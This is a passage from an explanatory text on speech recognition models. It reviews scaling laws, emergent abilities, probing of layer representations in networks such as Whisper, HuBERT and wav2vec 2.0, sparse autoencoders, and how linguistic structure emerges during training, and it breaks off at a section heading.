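Chen and colleagues also tested the same models on translating speech into English. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a human translation. Larger models did much better on four of the five languages tested, but hardly better on Japanese, for which the training data contained only one hour of speech with English translations.

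More of the same data didn't always help either. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data of the 1-billion-parameter model from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, the error rates for Korean, Polish and Dutch barely changed. They then added 180,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of YouTube recordings, and all three improved a lot. They conclude that extra data soon stops helping unless it adds variety. The Korean result is ambiguous, because YODAS also increased the amount of Korean about twelvefold. The Dutch result is better evidence, because YODAS less than doubled the hours of Dutch but helped more than the earlier eightfold increase in training data.

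Studies from 2026 also found that the value of extra data depends on what researchers measure and which network they train. *Monsoon* (2026), which records spontaneous speech in Indian languages, fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 1,000 hours and then on the full collection of about 3,500. In Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, the additional hours cut errors by 11 to 14% on one test set and by 21 to 25% on a group of others. These figures correspond to exponents of about −0.1 and −0.2. If the trends continued, halving the error would take roughly 1,000 times as much data on the first test set and 30 times as much on the others. Both results come from the same recogniser and training recordings, so the exponent can't be a property of the recogniser alone.

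*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares two networks on six languages. MMS, a multilingual speech model, gained only 0.7 percentage points when the data grew from 150 to 450 hours. Phi-4, a language model that accepts speech, kept improving up to 300 hours on five of the languages but got 5 points worse on Swahili.

Repeating old recordings is a poor substitute for collecting new ones, at least when there are few to begin with. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), researchers taught a small Whisper model 50 languages. Going through 1,000 clips per language three times gave a character error rate 9.1 points lower than going through 100 clips 24 times, at about the same cost. (Character error rate, or CER, is WER with characters in place of words.)

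Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, offer a reason why some data runs into a higher floor. Imagine a microphone that cuts off the high frequencies that distinguish "f" from "s". Collecting more recordings from it helps a network use the remaining clues, but can't restore the missing ones. They define a recording method's information resolution, ρ, as the fraction of the original sound's information about the words that survives. Their law is

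L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) ρ^−ν + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the exponents α and β are now positive. E is the floor for undamaged data. If nothing is lost, ρ is 1 and the law reduces to the ordinary one. Below 1, the network needs more data to reach the same loss, and the last term raises the floor. Han and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks of several sizes on audiobooks. When they re-encoded the sound reversibly, the exponents stayed about the same. When they compressed it so that detail was lost, the floor rose.

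Accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, joined Whisper's encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained the combination on 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. A common recipe, which ends by training all the parts together, gave a character error rate (CER) of 10.4%. Fine-tuning the encoder on its own first and omitting the joint stage gave a CER of 8.2% with half the computation. A scaling law fitted to the common recipe would have overestimated the error of the better one.

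*GSLM2* (2026) separates two ways in which a design can improve the curve of error against data. It studies networks that learn to continue speech without using text, and measures their error on language tests. A better method of turning sound into discrete units changed the exponent from −0.040 to −0.055, so each doubling of the data removed 3.7% of the remaining error instead of 2.7%. Modelling several streams of these units at once mostly lowered the whole curve by a constant factor. The two kinds of improvement can look alike in a small experiment, but the benefit of a better exponent grows with the amount of data.

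### From loss to useful scores

Most scaling laws predict loss, so forecasting accuracy also requires knowing how loss relates to the score on a task. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, examined this relationship in 64 networks that learned to predict the next piece of sound or text. Ranking the networks by loss on new recordings gave almost the same order as ranking them by WER, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But among the networks with the lowest losses, WER improved more slowly than the overall trend.

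They also asked how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. The best number of parameters grew as the 0.367th power of the computation, and the best amount of data as the 0.579th power. A tenfold increase in the budget therefore calls for about 2.3 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as much data. A well-known earlier study of text models had recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

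Predicting an actual score is harder than predicting a ranking. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026), which covers speech-generating models of up to about 11.5 billion parameters, reports large errors in its first trials, whether task scores were predicted directly or from the loss. Small pilot runs can also mislead. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) describes networks that learn to match sounds with written descriptions. Below about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, extra computation barely improved their scores on speech, though it helped with music and other sounds from the start. An engineer who only ran tests below that level might have concluded that scale doesn't help with speech.

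### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Delays like this come up in a wider dispute about "emergent abilities", which large models have and small ones lack. In the original, stricter sense, an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom *Emergence* (2025) quotes, argued in 2023 that many jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric.

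Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a recogniser's errors are independent, and we count a ten-word sentence as correct only if every word is right. The probability of a perfect sentence is then the word accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Words correct | Sentences perfect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

While word accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the sentence score stays close to zero. It then rises sharply, although the recogniser has not changed suddenly.

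Chen and colleagues report several emergent abilities in their recognisers, using the looser definition and acknowledging the metric objection in a footnote. Some of their examples look gradual. One is the ability to mishear a foreign language as sensible English, which does not appear at any single step in model size. The team had the models transcribe other languages, including Afrikaans, as if they were English, and the 9-billion-parameter model turned one sentence into "All the birds catch the worm." They used a separate language model to score how implausible the English was. The score fell from 1,338 for the smallest recogniser through 728, 559, 491 and 436 to 372, then rose to 429 for the largest.

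Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could learn from examples. They gave the models transcribed clips of Quechua, a language absent from the training data, and asked them to transcribe a new clip. They report that only the two largest models could use a third example. But for the models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the third example raised the CER by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, which is weak evidence that they can't use it.

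The sharpest contrast came when the team gave the models a list of rare words that might occur in a recording. With this list, the smallest model's WER on clean audiobooks rose from 4% to 98%, mostly because it often produced no text at all. The next larger model's WER fell from 2.7% to 2.4%. This difference is real for anyone using the models, but it could have a gradual cause. A decoder stops as soon as the end-of-text marker becomes slightly more probable than the next word, and every remaining word then counts as an error. Measuring that probability at each model size would show whether the change inside the networks was also sudden.

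The metric objection may not cover every case. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites evidence on both sides, including work that ties some jumps to particular levels of loss. Manakul and colleagues saw such a pattern on a test where the network picks the best ending for a written passage. Accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to 3.6, then rose to 32% as the loss fell to 3.4. Accuracy is a threshold measure, so the result fits both views. A smooth law for the loss would have helped an engineer predict the rise only if they already knew the loss at which it would begin.

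### Why power laws?

Power laws appear with speech, text and images, and in networks of many designs. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why they appear or what sets their exponents, though there are several serious candidate explanations.

The most popular explanation is that the error follows a power law because the frequencies of patterns in the data do. Some words, accents and turns of phrase are very common, and a great many are rare. Suppose the k-th most common pattern accounts for a share of the error proportional to k^−(1+a), and that a network with N parameters has learned a number of patterns proportional to N, starting with the most common. The shares of the patterns it hasn't learned then add up to an error proportional to N^−a.

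*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to predict, without adjustable numbers, how loss falls as the training set grows. The further apart two words are in a text, the less one reveals about the other. Suppose the strength of the connection between words n apart falls as n^−β. In a training set of P words, chance produces apparent connections of strength about 1/√P, so a network can only learn from real ones that are stronger. The distance over which it can use context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). As the context length n grows, the uncertainty about the next word falls towards its limit as n^−γ, so the loss above its floor should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

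Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in a collection of short stories and in Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched those of small text models they trained. The derivation assumes that the network quickly learns whatever lies within its reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks. It also covers only text prediction. A recogniser also uses sound, so a theory for speech would need corresponding statistics for sound.

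Power laws in the data can't fully explain scaling laws, because Barkeshli and colleagues produced scaling laws without them. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking along links at random, and trained a two-layer model to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law, both with more parameters and with more data. Part of the reason may be that the error of an average shrinks in a regular way as the sample grows. Because of this, even a program that just counts how often each point follows another has an expected loss of about E + B/D after D steps, where E and B are constants.

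Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that general features of current networks fix the exponents:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures how long training has lasted, m is the width of the network, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. In this account, the first term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's final numbers into probabilities. Softmax makes the slopes shrink as the network becomes confident. The second term comes from storing more features than the network has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. The third arises because many layers make similar corrections, and their errors average out. In the same account, the data affects the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents. The formula fits published results for several families of text models.

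Liu and Gore therefore disagree with Cagnetta and colleagues about whether the data can change an exponent. Results from Barkeshli and colleagues, who trained models on progressively simpler imitations of English, partly support each side. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the language became simpler, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. In the speech experiments in *GSLM2*, a new way of encoding the sound changed the exponent for data, which seems to count against fixed exponents. However, these experiments aren't a clean test, because the results concern errors on language tests and the fitted formula has no floor.

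All these mechanisms produce curves of the same general shape, so a researcher can't tell from a power law which of them is at work. A power law also doesn't show what the network has learned. For example, the character error rate of Chen and colleagues' models on Taiwanese Mandarin fell from 50.2% at 0.25 billion parameters to 18.7% at 18 billion, mostly because the larger models were better at choosing the right character. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a recogniser can identify every sound correctly and still write the wrong text. When the team converted the transcripts to a common form in which such differences no longer counted as errors, even small models did well and size made little difference.

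## What do the layers of a speech network represent?

Researchers study what a speech network represents by examining the activations of its layers, which come without labels. The usual method, probing, tests whether a small classifier can predict a property, such as the current phoneme or the speaker's accent, from the activations. Researchers have to choose the property in advance. With a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, they can extract features without choosing properties first, but they have to name the features afterward.

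### How a probe works

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, probed DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that turns sound into letters. They wanted to know whether it represented phonemes, although its training data contained no phoneme labels and English spelling is a poor guide to them. To spell "bought", for example, the network has to write a "g" that nobody pronounces. The procedure is still much the same today:

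1. Train the recogniser, then freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on recordings in which people have marked where each speech sound begins and ends. Belinkov and Glass used TIMIT, a collection of read American English sentences labelled with 60 kinds of speech sound, a somewhat finer set than the phonemes.
3. Save one layer's activations for each short frame of sound, together with the label of that frame.
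4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations.
5. Test the probe on other recordings, and repeat for every layer.

The simplest probe is linear:

P(h) = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activations at one frame, W holds a row of weights for each possible label, and b holds one extra number per label. The formula gives each label a score, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. With 768 activations per frame and 38 phonemes, the probe has 38 × 768 + 38 = 29,222 adjustable numbers. The probe just adds up weighted activations, so it works well only if the layer's activations already separate the phonemes.

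Belinkov and Glass used a probe slightly more powerful than a linear one to identify speech sounds from the layers of DeepSpeech2. On the best of the network's seven recurrent layers, which pass information from one moment to the next, the probe was right on 33.67% of frames. Always answering "s", the most common sound, would be right on 7.25%. Accuracy generally rose up to the fifth recurrent layer and then fell. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the top layers represent the longer stretches of sound needed for spelling and lose some local detail. The probe reached 37.77% on the best recurrent layer of a smaller version of the recogniser, even though that version had a higher word error rate, 15% against 12%.

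### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may score highly because the layer represents the property or because the probe itself has learned to work it out. At the extreme, a probe attached to the raw recording could be a complete speech recogniser, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a network that processes text, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag for every occurrence, so that "rice" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help with this task, and a probe can only succeed by memorising the tag of each word. They then calculated

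selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has relied on something other than the property they are testing for. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the layer lacks the property.

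The control can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task is one that only memorises. Memorising is not enough for the real task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control tests something rather different.

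Speech researchers sometimes use a simpler control, training a second set of probes on shuffled labels. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026), these probes mostly stayed near chance. This control guards against some mistakes, such as crediting a probe for accuracy that comes from uneven class sizes. But shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new frames, so even a very powerful probe would fail on them. The control therefore can't measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

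Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same layout is a harder test. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that probes identified speakers less accurately from the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 than from a network with random parameters, so training had apparently made speakers harder to identify. The random network may have done better because even random layers mix information from many moments, which averages out the words and leaves the voice.

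### From pitch to phonemes to words

In the standard picture from many such experiments, the low layers of a self-supervised speech model represent acoustic properties and the speaker's voice, while phonemes and then words become easiest to read in the middle or upper layers. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review, the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 then return to phonetic and acoustic information. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), an early source of this picture, found that phonetic information peaked around layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0. In a larger version, layers 12 to 18 represented word identity about equally well.

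In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues trained 12-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and probed every layer, mainly to study changes during training. In the finished networks, probes recovered the speaker's pitch in hertz best from the first layer, with an R² of 0.89 for HuBERT and 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0. In HuBERT's middle layers, R² fell as low as 0.69. Probes recovered pitch relative to the speaker's own range about equally well at all depths, with a slight peak in the middle. The middle layers therefore seem to keep information about whether a voice is high for that person while losing some information about its absolute pitch.

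Tanibata and colleagues found a different pattern for phonemes, which they measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In HuBERT, F1 rose from about 0.68 in the lowest three layers to about 0.75 in layers 7 to 10. In wav2vec 2.0, it peaked at 0.83 in layer 8 and dropped to 0.69 in the last layer. The drop makes sense because wav2vec 2.0's final layer is trained to pick out the true sound from decoys, and the exact sound matters more for this than its phoneme. HuBERT is trained to predict group labels instead, and other studies found that phonemes stay readable through its final layers. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) likewise concludes that the location of phoneme and word information depends on the training task.

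Rahul and colleagues found a similar order in Gemma-4-12B, a very different network. This Google language model accepts sound without a separate speech encoder. A single matrix converts each 40-millisecond frame into the model's internal format, and 48 language-model layers do all the remaining processing.

| Property | Best layer | Score there | Score in layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
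| Which known speaker (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Speaker's gender (F1) | 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Speech sound, 57 kinds (F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

The order of the peaks matters more than their exact layers, because scores were nearly as high in several neighbouring layers. Scores for speaker identity were within 5% of the best from layer 3 to layer 8, and scores for speech sounds were within 5% from layer 8 to layer 11. All the recordings were clean American English, read aloud.

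These scores measure how easily a linear probe can read a property. No layer can contain information about a recording that the recording lacks, so a rise in the score from one layer to the next means the network has rearranged the information or gathered it from other moments. A fall is harder to interpret, because the layer may have discarded the property or may represent it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention, not just a probe.

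### Gender, accent and meaning in Whisper

Whisper was trained to produce the correct text, but its encoder also represents properties that never appear in a transcript. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) took a large version of Whisper with 32 encoder layers, averaged the encoder's activations over each clip, and trained linear probes on the averages.

A probe for the speaker's gender reached 94.6% accuracy at layer 25, up from 55.5% before the first layer. Qwen2-Audio, which passes the output of the same encoder to a language model, answered correctly 87.8% of the time when asked in words for the speaker's gender. The probe could therefore get more of this information from the encoder than the complete system did. Another probe distinguished the cleaner part of an audiobook collection from the more difficult part with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27.

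Layer 25 is well into the upper half of the encoder, which doesn't fit a simple rule that the low layers hold information about voices. But gender is a much coarser property than a speaker's identity, and it also remained readable through Gemma's last layer. Studies of disordered speech point to the middle layers of Whisper's encoder. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) cites a study in which layers 13 to 15 of a medium-sized Whisper were best for detecting dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech.

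Glazer and colleagues report that a probe at layer 22 of Whisper distinguished four English accents (Indian, New Zealand, South African and Welsh) with 97.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Their appendix gives lower figures of 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. These may come from a different test, because the appendix scores for individual accents are all multiples of 2%, as 50 clips per accent would produce, whereas the 97.0% comes from 337 clips. All these figures are far above chance, but it remains unclear how accurately a probe can read accent from Whisper.

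The most surprising of these results led Glazer and colleagues to conclude that the encoder represents meaning, which is usually attributed to the decoder. They synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. The probes' accuracy rose towards the top of the encoder and averaged 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

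Sound alone could explain part of this. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and a probe could learn these endings without any information about meaning. Countries were the easiest category to separate, averaging 91.2%, against 72.6% for clothing. Glazer and colleagues don't report a control for the form of the words.

### Are these words, or only their phonemes?

The same doubt applies to probes that identify words. If a layer represents the sounds of "rice" in order, a probe can identify the word from them, even if nothing in the network represents the word as a unit. Huo and Dunbar tested this in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) by subtracting the phoneme information and probing what was left.

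They used the 12-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and a set of English audiobook recordings containing 8,217 different words. Every frame had two labels, its phoneme and its word. For each phoneme p they estimated m(p), roughly the average activation over all frames with that phoneme, and computed

r = h − m(p)

for each frame. Suppose the frame comes from the vowel of "rice". The subtraction removes what this vowel has in common across all words. What remains, r, might still reflect the neighbouring "r" and "s", so Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure with longer units. They subtracted averages for diphones, which are pairs of phonemes, and then for triphones, which are a phoneme with both its neighbours.

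Averaging over a triphone could remove an entire word when that word has only three phonemes, as "rice" does. Huo and Dunbar therefore left out examples where the sequence covered the whole word. They would estimate the average for "rice" from longer words that contain the same sounds, such as "price".

Before any subtraction, a linear probe identified words with a little over 90% accuracy in the best layers, which were 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting single phonemes left the overall pattern intact, and subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more, mainly in the earlier layers. Subtracting triphones caused a large drop in most layers, but much of the word information survived in the best ones. In those layers, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell substantially but stayed well above the 50.3% achievable by always guessing the most common word for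 each triphone.

Huo and Dunbar also checked that the subtraction had worked. In layer 9 of HuBERT, it reduced the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give 11.6%, so some phoneme information remained. When they included the one-phoneme words they had left out, the phoneme probe's accuracy fell below 16% in the first ten layers of both networks. The remaining phoneme information varied little between the middle layers, while word accuracy varied a lot, which suggests that the two probes rely on different information.

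HuBERT learns to fill in gaps of at least 200 milliseconds, about three phonemes, by predicting a label for each frame. A network could plausibly do this with local sounds alone, so the result isn't a trivial consequence of the training task. But Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that the surviving information could be a record of more distant phonemes rather than a separate representation of each word. They didn't subtract sequences longer than three phonemes, because their averages for these would have been unreliable. The experiment supports only the claim that, at each moment within a word, certain layers contain enough information beyond the current sound and its immediate neighbours to identify the word. It doesn't show whether the networks represent anything about the word's grammar or meaning.

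### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes can only find properties that someone thought to test. Reading each number in the activations separately doesn't solve this, because a single number often rises for several unrelated sounds. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (numbers per position). Under this hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of values across the whole layer, and the directions overlap. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) applies the hypothesis to Whisper, then uses the resulting features to reduce invented text.

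A layer with only two numbers can show how this could work. Three arrows of length 1 point out from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a feature. The reading for a feature is the sum of the layer's two activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves the right answer. If the first two are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is. Two numbers can therefore represent three features without confusion if the features rarely occur together, as would usually be the case for sneezing, whispering and guitar music.

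A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate such overlapping features:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x holds the activations at one moment, and f holds the strengths of a much larger number of candidate features. The second line adds up the directions of the active features (the columns of W₂) to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. The function σ sets all but the strongest features to zero, so the SAE has to describe each moment with a few features. Researchers hope these will correspond to recognisable things.

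*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of a small Whisper model and a standard HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The SAEs expanded each layer's 768 numbers per position into 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

They then looked for the meaning of the features in several ways. They compared features with labelled recordings and found some for laughter, sighs and sneezing in both networks, and one in HuBERT's fourth layer that responded to whispering, with an F1 of 0.6. They also averaged the spectrograms around the moments when a feature was active, and found two features in HuBERT's layer 11 that mark the beginning and end of speech. Finally, they ran an automatic captioning program on the audio from such moments, and the captions suggested features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitar playing,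 among others.

Some features also correspond to phonemes. Aparin and colleagues gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper's last encoder layer and 89% for HuBERT's. This is a generous test, because many features can be active at once.

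### Do the same features come back?

An SAE starts from random parameters, so a second run with a different random seed may produce different features. Aparin and colleagues tested this on HuBERT. They counted two features as a match if the frames in which both were active made up more than half of the frames in which either was. They compared HuBERT's features with Whisper's in the same way. The results for speech recordings, out of 6,144 features per layer, were:

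| Layer | HuBERT features matched in a second run | HuBERT features matched in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (1.5%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1.1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2.0%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (2.9%) |

Aparin and colleagues describe the features as stable because more than half of them recur, which is true of layers 10 and 12 but not of the three lower layers in the table. Fewer of layer 12's features recurred on other kinds of recording, with 37% recurring on music and 30% on everyday sounds.

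Hardly any features matched between the two networks. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, since HuBERT learned from untranscribed English speech and Whisper from transcribed speech in many languages. Comparing features one by one may exaggerate the difference. If Whisper's SAE splits a vowel into three features and HuBERT's into two, it's possible that none of them match, even though both networks represent the vowel. Still, people can't use a list of features from one speech network to interpret another.

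SAEs for text models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. Many of the others were different ways of dividing the same small group of dimensions, as two maps of the same field can have grids set at different angles.

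A feature that corresponds to a speech sound is rarely the only one that does. Using recordings of five people naming letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues ranked the features of HuBERT's last layer by how well they distinguished "A" from other vowels. They then deleted features from the top of the ranking, retraining a classifier as they went. The classifier could hardly recognise "A" after they had deleted 1,152 features, or 19%, but it still recognised the other vowels until they had deleted more than 27%. They base their summary that erasing a concept takes 19 to 27% of the features on this result. Erasing accents took about 2,000 deletions, whereas researchers working on text have removed some concepts by deleting only tens of features.

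The percentage depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer recognise a vowel after only 160 to 400 features (3 to 6%) were deleted. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the penalty may stop a classifier from finding information that is still there. But they had fewer training examples than features, which made the unpenalised classifier unstable. The deletions only changed the classifier's input, so they measure how widely the information is spread, not what HuBERT needs.

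### Are the features better than plain probes?

If SAEs find the features that a network uses, those features should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this with a text model in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the activations, and made the tasks harder with scarce data, uneven classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. The SAE probes sometimes performed better on individual tasks, but adding them to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent gain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists further negative results, including a report from Google DeepMind.

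Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. When they fixed part of an SAE at random values, such as the directions of its features, it did nearly as well as a fully trained one. For instance, the random version scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained one 0.90. They also tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the types recovered only 7 to 9% of those features but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore approximate the activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

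These studies used text models or artificial data, but one result from *AudioSAE* agrees with their findings. A classifier needed only the best one or two SAE features to tell one vowel from the others, but it did equally well with the best one or two of HuBERT's original activations, so the SAE added nothing for that task.

Defenders of SAEs reply that such comparisons test the wrong use. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse for working with known concepts, but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. A plain probe for birdsong needs recordings already labelled as birdsong, while an SAE can find such a feature without any labels. The reply is reasonable, and the captioning program did suggest features that were missing from the labels of Aparin and colleagues' recordings. But discovery depends on naming features correctly, and the high score of the partly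 random SAEs suggests that people and programs can find plausible names too easily. A new feature is best treated as a suggestion until researchers have checked it with a plain probe or an intervention.

### What still has no name

Naming features is least reliable for speech itself. The captioning program had been trained mainly on music and other non-speech sounds, and most of its descriptions for both networks were some form of "speech". For example, it described a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Aparin and colleagues found no single feature that reliably detected breathing or animal noises, and suggest that the networks represent these sounds across many features.

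In Gemma, most of the properties that Rahul and colleagues tested with probes became harder to detect from about layer 12 onwards, a quarter of the way through the network. The later layers may represent words, sentences or something that has no everyday name. The probes don't show which, because they covered only the sound, the speaker and where words begin.

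## What does a speech network learn first?

Probes on a finished network show where it represents a property, but not when or why the property became readable. To find out, researchers save checkpoints throughout training and test every layer of each one. Two detailed studies from 2026 do this for the self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both conclude that properties close to the raw sound become readable early and more abstract ones late.

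### Nine measurements at every layer

For *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on 831 hours of Dutch conversations, interviews, news broadcasts and audiobooks. Two networks use the wav2vec 2.0 training method, and the other four use HuBERT's, with two for each of its two stages. The networks in each pair differ only in their random starting values, so a pattern that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The team saved a checkpoint after every step at first and then at growing intervals, and analysed every thousandth step up to 100,000.

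They looked for nine kinds of structure: acoustic properties, speech sounds, two properties of syllables, the forms of words, word meaning, the difference between words that sound alike, parts of speech, and syntax (which words in a sentence depend on which others). All the test recordings came from one male narrator, so differences between voices couldn't distort the scores.

A classifier's accuracy can miss small changes between checkpoints, so the team mostly measured how the activations are arranged. For categories such as speech sounds, they found the directions that best separate the categories and then calculated a silhouette score on new examples:

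s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from one example to the others in its category, and b is the average distance to the examples in the nearest other category. The value of s is near 0 if "s" and "f" sounds are thoroughly mixed, and approaches 1 if they form two tight clusters far apart.

The team used different tests for other levels. For example, many Dutch verbs sound the same in the present and past tense, so the team checked whether two recordings of the same tense had more similar activations than two recordings of different tenses. Guessing would be right half the time. For syntax, they trained a probe to recover the grammatical links between words in a sentence.

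Some of this structure might be readable from any network that processes sound, so the team ran the same tests on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound. That training data may still have included some speech. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 8% of the environmental sound used to train such models contains speech.

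### From acoustics to syntax

In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 model, the acoustic score rose sharply during the first 10,000 steps, then stayed about the same. Most of the linguistic scores also began rising immediately but overtook the non-speech baseline only at around 10,000 steps. The part-of-speech score overtook it at around 25,000 steps and the syntax score at around 50,000. The layers where each property is easiest to read settled between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and hardly moved afterwards. When de Heer Kloots and colleagues continued training to 200,000 steps, only the syntax score kept improving consistently.

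A probe can get a fairly good syntax score by linking every word to its neighbour, because grammatically connected words are often adjacent, so the score needs a further check. In all the speech-trained networks, the probe's links eventually matched the true structure better than they matched a simple chain of neighbours. In the non-speech network, they matched the chain better. Orhan and colleagues found the same contrast between a wav2vec 2.0 trained on English and others trained on French, music or environmental sound, so the English network had apparently learned some grammar from recordings alone.

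They also tracked the English network over time and found a similar order, with phonemes first, then a weak form of word meaning, then syntax. The timing differed, however, and phonemes emerged after about 90,000 steps in their study. They tested whether the distances between vowels in the network match differences in how people pronounce them, which is a stricter test than whether the network can tell the vowels apart. A statement such as "the network learns phonemes by step 10,000" is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a description of the test.

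### Boundaries before identities

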